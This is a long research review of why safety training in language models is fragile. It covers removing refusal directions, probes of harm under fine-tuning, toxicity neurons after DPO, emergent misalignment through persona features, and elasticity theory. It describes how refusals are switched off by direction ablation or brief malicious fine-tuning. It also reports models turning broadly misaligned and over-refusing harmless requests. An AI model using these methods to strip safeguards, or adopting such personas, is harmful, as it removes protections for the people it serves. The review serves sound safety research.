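A model's activations at a given layer and token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found a single direction in each model's space that controls refusal. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

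Qwen 72B answered 8.5% of 159 harmful requests before the direction was removed and 78.0% after. Llama 2 7B went from 0% to 22.6% with Meta's standard safety instructions in the prompt, and reached 79.9% without them. Anyone running the model can leave those instructions out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights. MMLU scores, a measure of general ability, changed by at most 1.4 points in the largest model of each of the five families. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions on misinformation and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

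More than one such direction controls refusal, contrary to the earlier claim. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimization and found several that work independently, as well as cones in which every direction controls refusal. Their directions also reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average, so part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw came from an imprecise direction. Because the search was for directions whose removal is enough on its own to make a model comply, each additional one is another point at which the safeguard can fail rather than a backup.

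Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, widened the question to 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of requests that are incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the kinds unrelated to safety. Erasing a single direction is therefore enough to switch off nearly all safety refusals, but "a single direction" is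 a poor description of how the model represents them.

Arditi and colleagues were careful to say that their direction might stand for harm or danger instead of refusal itself. The distinction matters for fine-tuning, because a model that has stopped refusing might have lost the difference between harmful and harmless requests, or might still represent it and comply anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all trained on ordinary data. On each original model they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations and scores a request as harmful or harmless. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured

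d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

and divided the d′ of the fine-tuned model by that of the original. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as it did before. Cao and colleagues took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer begins. In 84 of the 138 models, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten points, which they counted as weakened refusal. The table gives median values.

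| What the probe separates | End of request, refusal weakened | End of request, refusal kept | Just before answer, refusal weakened | Just before answer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| The same, with requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Long and short requests | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the separation remained even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, it shrank as compliance grew, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all the models. The length reading in the bottom row is a control. Fine-tuning disturbs the position before the answer in general, but the harmfulness reading follows the loss of refusals much more closely than the length reading does. The result is less clear for requests from new sources, where the probe was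 weaker to begin with.

Ordinary fine-tuning thus seems to leave a model's representation of harm mostly intact but make it less likely to lead to a refusal. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found the same after training on harmful examples. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the answer causes the lost refusals.

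### Toxicity bypassed

The idea that safety training leaves the underlying behaviour intact goes back to Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used direct preference optimisation to train GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, to write less toxic text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

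Before the training, Lee and colleagues had identified neurons that push the output towards insults and obscenities. Afterwards, the weights of these neurons had barely changed, and every set of parameters in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons fired less. When the researchers made just seven of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458.

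Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Giving only the toxic neurons the activity levels they have after training reproduced 24% of the improvement in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of this type. Roughly half of the neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, with a small net reduction.

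Even after the correction, the finding that training barely altered the weights still holds, so it is hard to argue that training erased anything. But reducing the activity of a few toxic neurons is only a minor part of how the training works, and an almost negligible part in the newer models. Both studies also concern toxic language in models that continue a text, which is a different behaviour from refusing a request.

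### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the task it was trained on. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Emergent misalignment is the name for this effect, in which training on a narrow bad task produces broadly harmful behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other domains, during reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and in models that had never had safety training. The last case shows that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals, since those models had no trained refusals to lose.

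The study traced the effect to a few features in the models' activations that correspond to misaligned personas, or characters a model can adopt. The most influential feature corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a model misaligned, and suppressing it made the model aligned again. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data also reversed the misalignment, even when the data was unrelated to safety. If a model learns from bad code that it is playing a malicious character, it makes sense that it would play that character in other conversations too.

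In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Misaligned training strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened those connected with safety and with being an assistant. Steering a single feature caused up to 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and steering in the other direction brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misaligned answers. To find out where the features come from, they searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text associated with the features, and found stories about villains and domination.

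If personas come from pretraining, they should exist before any harmful fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this by extracting the persona directions before training any misaligned model and comparing them with random directions as a control. This is stronger evidence than finding a persona in a model that is already misaligned, where it could be a by-product of the fine-tuning.

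In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when steering vectors form. They searched 17 checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, for vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, because the method only works on a model that can already write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

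The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, after all of its post-training, even though the first ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Post-training weakened the model's response to the evil and sycophancy vectors, mostly during preference training, but did not replace the directions. The effects were moderate. In base models, steering raised the average evil score by 10 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, from a starting value below 2. The results partly carried over to a second model, Apertus-8B, where most of the evil vectors from earlier in pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

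*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an alternative to the persona account, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart rather than only making a bad one more prominent. The study suggests distinguishing the two explanations by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep answering questionnaires as each persona would. If the assistant still turns malicious while the other characters remain distinct, a shift towards a bad persona is enough to explain the effect.

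### Compact handles and easy removal

When a model's behaviour depends on a few opening tokens, a direction in its activations or a persona feature, developers can set that behaviour with little training, and someone else can reset it with just as little. The experiment that protected the first five tokens fits this account well, as does the reversal of emergent misalignment with a little harmless data, because the same mechanism can be used to produce the misalignment or remove it.

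Compactness does not seem to be the only reason refusals are fragile, because spreading them more widely did not make them durable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening, which moved its predictions away from the base model's much deeper into the answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the new version continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also lost less safety after benign fine-tuning. Training on harmful examples still broke it, though in several cases less completely than the original.

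The toxicity studies support the same conclusion. In GPT-2, preference training reduced toxicity mostly through small changes spread over all the neurons, yet changing seven neurons was enough to undo it. Removing a behaviour may therefore require changing much less of the model than is involved in producing it, and spreading the behaviour over more of the model will not protect it if a small change can still remove it.

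It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning acts on the same directions researchers use to steer refusals. Joad and colleagues argue that steering reduces a complex structure to a single control, so successful steering along one direction does not show that the model's own computation is that simple. Cao and colleagues found that activations measured before the answer closely track the loss of refusals, but these activations also shifted in models that kept refusing.

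What a model learns in pretraining must be part of the explanation. Removing a refusal produces a harmful answer only if the model can already write one, and the villains that Vetter and colleagues traced were already in the pretraining text. In TamperBench, base models with no safety training were about as harmful after malicious fine-tuning as their post-trained versions, which would be odd if the attack only disabled a refusal mechanism that safety training had added.

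## Theories of why a little fine-tuning undoes safety training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the fragility of safety training to the fact that pretraining uses far more text. It uses the term "elasticity" for a post-trained model's tendency to return towards its pretraining behaviour when trained further. A simpler argument, which doesn't depend on pretraining, is that fine-tuning works the same way whatever the data contain, so restoring refusals should be about as easy as removing them, unless something favours one direction.

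### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. If a model gives the next token probability p, the ideal code for that token is −log₂ p bits long, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Pretraining minimizes the total length of these codes over a dataset, apart from the unit, so predicting text well and compressing it well are the same task. The fewer bits per token a dataset takes, the better the model fits it.

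They then describe each dataset as a branching tree of possible texts, in which every branch has a probability. A model of limited size can capture the tree only down to a certain depth. If it learns from several datasets together, it learns the average of their trees, weighted by size:

p(text) = (|D₁| × p₁(text) + |D₂| × p₂(text) + |D₃| × p₃(text)) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the large pretraining set, D₂ is the small alignment set, and D₃ is a disturbance that is smaller still, such as the data for malicious fine-tuning. The theorem describes how the fit to D₁ and D₂ changes as D₃ grows, when k = |D₁|/|D₂| is very large and l = |D₃|/|D₂| is very small. The cost of D₂ rises, the cost of D₁ falls slightly, and

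rate of change for D₂ ≈ −C × k × rate of change for D₁

where C is a positive constant whose value the theorem leaves open.

A made-up case shows where the factor k comes from. Suppose the pretraining text responds to dangerous requests in three ways, equally often: with a refusal, with a harmful answer, or with a change of subject. The alignment set contains only refusals and the disturbance contains only harmful answers. If the size of D₂ counts as 1, the model refuses with probability

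p(refusal) = (k/3 + 1) / (k + 1 + l)

As l grows from zero, the loss on the refusals in D₂ rises at a rate of 1/(k + 1), because the harmful answers make refusals a smaller share of the training data. The loss on the pretraining text falls at a rate of 1/(k(k + 1)), because the alignment data had shifted the model slightly towards refusals and D₃ shifts it back. The loss on the alignment data therefore rises exactly k times as fast as the loss on the pretraining text falls, so C is 1 in this case.

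With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 200 million tokens of alignment data, k is 10,000. If C is 1, a disturbance that shortens the encoding of the pretraining text by a millionth of a bit per token lengthens the encoding of the alignment data by a hundredth of a bit per token. If C is 0.01, the increase is only a ten-thousandth of a bit. The theorem allows either value of C. It implies that doubling the pretraining text doubles the ratio between the two changes, but it doesn't determine how large that ratio is for any actual model. It also doesn't estimate how many examples it takes to undo safety training, because it constrains only the ratio of the changes, not their absolute sizes.

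Ji and colleagues compare the result to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in the model's loss on that dataset corresponds to extension. Pretraining is a stiff spring that hardly stretches, and alignment is a soft one that does nearly all the stretching. The analogy fits the sizes of the changes but not their directions, since both springs get longer while the two losses move in opposite directions. The word "elasticity" can also mislead, because a stretched spring returns by itself when released, while a model's weights change only with further training.

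### Testing the assumptions

The theorem treats the model as if it had learned from all the data at once, but the developer pretrains first and aligns afterwards, and an attacker trains last. In the made-up case with k at 10,000, adding the alignment data raises the probability of a refusal only from 33.33% to 33.34%, whereas real safety training makes a model refuse nearly every such request. Undoing that gain would take a disturbance twice the size of the alignment set, and ten examples would have almost no effect. Pooling the data therefore produces the lopsided ratio between D₁ and D₂ but not the fragility the theorem is meant to explain. The fragility must come from the order of training or from something else the theorem omits.

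In the made-up case, the fit to the alignment data worsens at a rate of 1/(k + 1), which gets smaller as k grows. The ratio rises with k only because the fit to the pretraining text changes even less. The formulas in a proof by Ji and colleagues behave the same way, so the theorem does not establish that models pretrained on more text lose their safety training faster. The evidence for that comes from experiments, including some in the same paper.

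Ji and colleagues say the main weakness of their theory is a different assumption, that the probabilities of texts follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters for every dataset. In a Pareto distribution, a few items can be much more common than the rest. One of their proofs puts C at 1/α², where a larger α makes very common items rarer, and assumes that α is large. With α at 10, the factor of 10,000 shrinks to 100. A large α is also unrealistic for ordinary language, where most continuations are far less likely than average. With α at 10, even the least likely continuation would have nine-tenths of the average probability.

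Even whether the model's fit to the pretraining data improves or worsens depends on the assumptions. In the proof that gives 1/α², the fit to both the alignment data and the pretraining data worsens. On the Peking University project page, the fit to the pretraining data improves, under the added condition that the alignment data and the disturbance each resemble a part of the pretraining data. The made-up case above also assumes this. The condition is reasonable for refusals and harmful answers, since the web contains both, but it means that the return towards pretraining depends on what the disturbance contains and not only on its size.

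The theorem also concerns how well a model fits data, which only loosely indicates whether it will refuse. Suppose a refusal is 100 tokens long and fine-tuning cuts the probability of its first token from 99% to 1% without changing the other 99 predictions. The model now almost never refuses, yet its average loss on the refusal has risen by less than 0.07 bits per token. Conversely, a model that learns to refuse in different words fits its old alignment data much worse but is just as safe. Since safety training acts mostly on the opening tokens of an answer, an average over whole answers is a particularly poor measure of it.

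If fine-tuning simply returned a model to its pretraining behaviour, the model would lose skill at answering questions as well as its refusals. The alignment set teaches both, and the theorem does not distinguish between them. Yet the Llama 3 chat models in TamperBench lost most of their refusals but kept their skill at answering. A defender of the theory could reply that harmful training examples are themselves direct answers to questions, so in practice they preserve that skill. But then the content of the fine-tuning data explains which behaviour survives much better than the size of the pretraining set does.

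### Later work on elasticity

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, applied the idea to individual training examples. They suspected that an example pulls a model back towards pretraining when the aligned model's prediction is far from the target answer, which produces a large gradient. They selected 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with medium gradients and 3,000 at random from Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions, and trained copies of two chat models on each selection. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past each model's refusals.

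| Model | Before | Middling gradients | Random | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

The models trained on the examples with the largest gradients also ended up closest to the pretrained model's predictions and furthest from the aligned model's. This fits elasticity, but there is a simpler explanation. Many of these examples were short-answer tasks, whose terse targets differ from a chat model's wordy style. Training on them removes some of that style, which makes the model more like a base model regardless of the relative sizes of the datasets.

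Bach and colleagues therefore also compared the direction of each gradient with the step from the aligned weights back to the pretrained weights, using only the weights that alignment had changed most. In parts of the final layer, examples with larger gradients lined up slightly better with that step, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. The middle layers showed no relationship. They call this preliminary support, which seems right, because if elasticity were the main cause of lost refusals, the link would probably be stronger and appear in more of the model.

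Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory that follows training step by step, so it does not need to pool the data. Let S be the probability that a model gives an aligned answer. In their simplest case, with one-token answers and no influence of one request on another, a training step changes S by

ΔS = η × S(1 − S) × [drive − S × N₊ + (1 − S) × N₋]

Here η is the size of the step. The drive is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its non-aligned answers, and negative if the reverse is true. N₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is 1 if the model always gives the same refusal, and 0.1 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings. N₋ is the same measure for the non-aligned answers. Huang and colleagues call the two terms containing N₊ and N₋ the rebound force.

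The rebound pushes S down when S is near 1 and up when S is near 0, and it is stronger when the answers are narrower. The formula has no term for the pretraining data. If a model trains on its own outputs, the drive and the rebound cancel exactly. This is consistent with the small loss of safety that Fraser and colleagues saw when they trained Llama on its own answers.

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues took base models with only light instruction tuning, trained them to be safe, and then trained them on unsafe answers. The models quickly returned to their starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models first trained on bad advice returned just as quickly when they were then trained on good advice. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that aligned and misaligned states are both unstable. Elasticity would predict the same, though, because the starting models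 rarely gave misaligned answers, so a return to good behaviour was also a return to their original state.

Elasticity does not explain two other results. In one experiment, some models learned a single fixed refusal, some learned ten stock phrases, and others learned refusals in more varied wording and style. All started out equally safe, but those with narrower refusals lost safety faster, even when the later training data were harmless instructions. All versions of a model had the same amount of pretraining text, so that amount cannot explain the difference.

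The other result is that training leaves traces even after its effect on behaviour has been reversed. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on safe answers, reversed the training until the model's behaviour matched the starting level, and measured the average log-probability per token it still gave the safe answers. In one run, the starting model scored −1.376, a model given a short period of safety training before the reversal scored −1.152, and one given eight times as much scored −1.041. The models behaved alike but had not returned to the same state, and those with more safety training relearned safe behaviour faster. Bad training can also leave traces. A model that has recovered from emergent misalignment can relapse after a few more steps of bad training, so a good score on a safety test does not rule out lasting effects from earlier training.

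The researchers could not measure the two forces in a full-size model, so their experiments show only that behaviour changes as the theory predicts. The theory also covers only training on example answers, with limited data. It does not yet extend to preference training, which developers use for much of their safety training.

### The symmetry argument

In this formula, "aligned" is only a label for a set of answers, so swapping the aligned and non-aligned sets reverses the direction of every change without changing its size. For a model that can give only one refusal and one harmful answer, training on the harmful answer lowers the probability of refusal, S, at a rate of 2S²(1 − S), and training on the refusal raises it at a rate of 2S(1 − S)². Going from 99% refusals to 1% therefore takes exactly as much training as going from 1% to 99%.

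The refusal rate also falls much faster at first. Going from 50% refusals to 1% takes about 18 times as much training as going from 99% to 50%, because the updates are large while the model assigns a high probability to refusing and shrink as it learns to comply. Ji and colleagues interpret a fast fall followed by a slow one in their experiments as a sign of elasticity. The same pattern appears here without any pretraining data, so it is weak evidence for elasticity unless the slowdown comes at the pretrained model's level rather than simply near the bottom of the scale.

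Some evidence supports the symmetry, such as the reversal of emergent misalignment with a little harmless data. Qi and colleagues needed only a few examples to undo most of a far larger round of safety training, which is the obvious evidence against it, but the developer and the attacker had different tasks. The developer wants a model that refuses dangerous requests in any wording, answers harmless requests that look similar, and resists jailbreaks, while the attacker only wants compliance. The fair comparison would be with a developer who wants a model to refuse everything, and a handful of examples might be enough for that.

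If the symmetry between training toward safety and training away from it holds, safety training is no weaker than any other fine-tuning of the same size, and a model's behaviour depends mostly on who trained it last. Making safety training more durable than an attack would then require a method that affects the two directions differently.

### What could break the symmetry

If elasticity results from the imbalance between pretraining and alignment data, moving a model towards behaviour that is common in its pretraining text should take fewer examples than moving it away, and the gap should widen as the pretraining set grows relative to the alignment set. Elasticity should also help the developer when pretraining favours safe behaviour. A model whose pretraining text mostly showed dangerous requests being refused should drift back to refusing them after an attack. A fair test would have to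 match the two directions for starting probability and for the narrowness of the answers, since both affect the speed of change in the theory of Huang and colleagues.

Unequal access could explain the effect even if training were perfectly symmetric, with safety as easy to restore as to remove. Once someone downloads a model, the developer can't retrain that copy, whereas a provider of hosted fine-tuning can test the customer's model and train it again. If this explanation is right, the same model trained on the same harmful data should be unsafe as a download and much safer as a hosted service, and a tampered copy should recover quickly if the developer could retrain it. Fraser and colleagues got back a safer GPT-4o mini from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which fits the prediction, though the reason for the improvement is unknown. If access is what matters, better methods of teaching refusals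 will do little for open-weight models.

If data filtering kept a subject out of a model's pretraining text, training the model to give harmful answers on that subject should take more data than training it to refuse again. A few examples can bring out an ability the model already has, but they cannot teach it a new subject. Malicious fine-tuning should therefore remove the refusals as quickly as ever, while the answers stay vague or wrong until the attacker supplies enough text to teach the subject. Restoring the refusals would still take little training, because a model can decline to answer without knowing the subject.

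A developer could also try to shape the training landscape so that malicious fine-tuning takes many more steps than ordinary fine-tuning, or damages the model's general abilities so much that the result is useless to the attacker. Harmless fine-tuning would still work normally. However, the model might resist only the attacks its developer prepared for, because different data or settings move the weights in a different direction.

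## Experiments on the amount of pretraining text

If safety training is fragile because pretraining uses far more text than safety training does, a model pretrained on even more text should lose its refusals faster. Researchers can test this by taking checkpoints from a single pretraining run, giving each the same safety training, and then fine-tuning each on the same harmful data. But later checkpoints may lose their refusals faster simply because they learn faster from any examples, whether those teach refusal or compliance, so it helps to know first whether extra pretraining makes models easier to steer in general.

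### How far fine-tuning data goes

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much fine-tuning data pretraining saves. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code, some from scratch and some after pretraining on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. They then worked out how much extra Python a model without pretraining would have needed to predict code equally well. When fine-tuning data was scarce, this amount, D_T, followed a simple formula:

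D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the number of Python characters in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions. For pretraining on text, k was about 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pretraining helped as much as about 1,000 times that amount of Python would have. The formula gives about 470 times, which is reasonably close for a fit that covers several orders of magnitude.

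Dividing by D_F gives the value of pretraining per character of fine-tuning data:

D_T / D_F = k × N^β / (D_F)^(1 − α)

Each character of fine-tuning data counts for more as the fine-tuning set shrinks, about 6.6 times as much with a tenth of the data. Pretraining therefore helps most when examples are few, as they usually are in malicious fine-tuning. However, learning to predict code is a different task from learning to stop refusing, and Hernandez and colleagues tested only Python.

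Their formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining text, which they held fixed. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses one that does. It gives the loss after fine-tuning as

loss = E + (G + A × p^(−a)) × f^(−b)

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. It follows that one example is worth as much to the pretrained model as

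[(G + A) / (G + A × p^(−a))]^(1/b)

examples are to a model without pretraining. This number grows with p but levels off at (1 + A/G)^(1/b). If A were three times G and b were 0.5, for instance, an example could never be worth more than 16, however long pretraining lasted. So more pretraining makes fine-tuning data go further, with diminishing returns.

Pretraining can also reduce performance after fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues found that, with more than 100 million characters of Python to train on, their smallest models (about a million parameters) did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first. They call this ossification and suggest that pretraining can leave the weights less able to absorb new information. The effect appeared only with large fine-tuning sets, so it offers little protection against an attack that uses a hundred examples.

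### How often a fact must appear

Steering with a vector works best if the model represents the target concept linearly, as a direction in its activations. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied when such representations form in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They used about two dozen factual relations, such as the capital of a country. For each relation, they fitted a linear transformation that turns the model's representation of a subject ("France") into its representation of the answer ("Paris"). They used this transformation to edit the subject's representation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and counted how often the edit worked. They treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect linearity.

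The success rate of edits had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together in the pretraining text. OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, passed 90% once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, needed about 2,000 appearances, and OLMo-1B needed about 4,000. The timing of these appearances during pretraining made no difference, and common relations were already linear at the earliest checkpoint, after 41 billion tokens. A model can also recall a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. These pairs had appeared together about 21 times on average.

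With more pretraining text, a model represents more facts linearly because it sees each fact more often. If the pairs in a relation appear once in every 100 million tokens, OLMo-7B would reach the threshold after 100 billion tokens. If they appear once in every 10 billion, it would need 10 trillion. Extra pretraining should therefore matter most for rare subjects and hardly at all for common ones. Merullo and colleagues tested only facts, so it is a guess that cruelty or refusal has a similar threshold.

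### Steering at successive checkpoints

Studies that steer the checkpoints themselves disagree about when steering starts to work. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered CrystalCoder, an open 7-billion-parameter model, towards six emotions, after briefly training each checkpoint on dialogue so that it could follow instructions. Steering towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and stayed hard to steer. CrystalCoder could write angry text on request well before steering towards anger worked. Steering towards correct answers on four sets of multiple-choice questions lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at late ones, though on two of the sets it raised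 accuracy only at the last checkpoint.

Moskvoretskii et al. found usable vectors for traits such as evil within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3-7B's pretraining. The models and traits differ, but much of the gap between the results probably comes from the methods. Moskvoretskii et al. adjusted the steering strength to the size of each checkpoint's activations, which changes a lot during pretraining. She et al. used the same strength throughout, which may have suited late checkpoints better than early ones. She et al. also built their vectors from prompts that described emotional situations, while Moskvoretskii et al. used the model's own answers and discarded any that were incoherent or failed to show the trait.

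The two studies' results also differ on how steering relates to ability. In OLMo-3-7B, some checkpoints that could rarely act out a trait on request responded to steering as strongly as later ones that did it well. But vectors from later checkpoints had a stronger effect on the finished assistant, which was a clear benefit of more pretraining.

A third study, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), trains the vector instead of extracting it from activations. Its "shift adapter" learns one vector per layer and adds it unchanged to the activations for every input. Over 18 models and 17 tasks, these adapters reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% without adaptation. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the shift adapter had about 40,000 trainable parameters and LoRA had 9.2 million. Gröger and colleagues conclude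 that pretraining has already built the ability and that adaptation only has to switch it on. They also found that LoRA kept 61% of its gain on these tasks after they removed the part of its update that was the same for every input, so a constant shift is not the only way to switch the ability on.

The comparison was repeated on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a shift adapter raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On harder tasks, including science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining reached 105 billion tokens.

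The test with 42 non-Latin writing systems is more informative because the two methods gave different results. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in 40 to 42 of them, but a shift adapter managed only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter managed 38 to 41, so a constant vector could now produce behaviour that had earlier required a more complicated change to the model. This is good evidence that more pretraining makes a model easier to steer, but most of the improvement came within those 105 billion tokens, which are less than 3% of the 3.9 trillion in the main stage of OLMo-2-7B's pretraining. Once an ability had formed, shift adapters could bring it out at every later checkpoint.

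Gröger and colleagues also found that trained vectors steer much better than extracted ones. Across nine behaviours, shift adapters scored 0.68 for adherence to the target, while the best extracted vectors scored 0.17. When an extracted vector starts to work only late in pretraining, as the one for anger did in CrystalCoder, the extraction method may therefore just have missed a direction that was already there. None of these studies measured how easily a model's refusals can be removed.

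### Loss of safety in TinyLlama and Qwen

Ji and colleagues, who proposed the elasticity theory, tested safety using checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining. They trained each checkpoint on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The answers came from BeaverTails, a public collection of replies labelled safe or unsafe. A separate model scored the safety of the trained models' answers. They also ran a parallel experiment with positive film reviews in place of safe answers and negative reviews in place of unsafe ones.

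In both experiments, checkpoints with more pretraining lost the first behaviour faster at the start and more slowly later on. Ji and colleagues call the fast decline rebound, and attribute the slower decline to the model's resistance to leaving its pretraining behaviour once it has returned there. They saw the same trend for film reviews with checkpoints pretrained on 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens, and when they used direct preference optimisation for the second stage. Larger models behaved like models with more pretraining. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the first behaviour faster at the start, for both safety and film reviews. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters also rebounded, though they tested it only on film reviews.

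This is consistent with elasticity, but it could also happen because models with more pretraining learn faster. If the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens needed half as many examples as the one at 2 trillion to learn any given behaviour, its safety score would follow the same curve compressed into half as many examples. The score would fall more steeply at first and flatten out sooner, even without any pull towards pretraining behaviour.

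Another experiment by Ji and colleagues gives some support to this reading. They reversed the order for film reviews, training on negative ones first and positive ones second, and the larger Qwen models again returned faster. This result is also consistent with elasticity, since the model moves back towards where it started in both cases. But it means the faster return is not specific to losing good behaviour. They ran the reversed experiment only on models of different sizes, not on checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining.

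One could separate the two explanations by counting the examples each checkpoint needs in each direction. Faster learning should lower both counts together, while elasticity should widen the gap between them.

One of their results fits the theory poorly. In Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, models trained on a larger number of safe answers were safer at first, but less safe after the unsafe training, than models trained on fewer. In the spring analogy, a larger alignment set corresponds to a stiffer spring, so these models should have changed less. A possible explanation is that a model trained on 10,000 BeaverTails answers has already learned the style of the collection, so it only has to learn the change in content from the unsafe answers.

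The evidence is also limited for such a general claim. The safety comparison uses one small model and one collection of answers, and the amount of pretraining text increases by only half. Only the experiments on the tone of film reviews use a tenfold range, from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens. Ji and colleagues plot these results without giving the numerical values, and each curve averages over four amounts of safe or positive training, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They acknowledge that, because of the cost, they have not tested elasticity systematically throughout pretraining and alignment.

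### Training forwards and backwards

Ji and colleagues also tested whether it is easier to train a model back towards its starting point than away from it. They fine-tuned a base model on one dataset, saved a snapshot after each third of the data, and generated answers to a set of new prompts with each snapshot. They then trained an early snapshot on a later one's answers to go forwards, and the later snapshot on the early one's answers to go backwards. The table shows the training loss between the first and third snapshots.

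| Dataset | Base model | Backwards | Forwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 13B | 0.1835 | 0.2345 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.2011 | 0.2542 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 0.1825 | 0.2429 |
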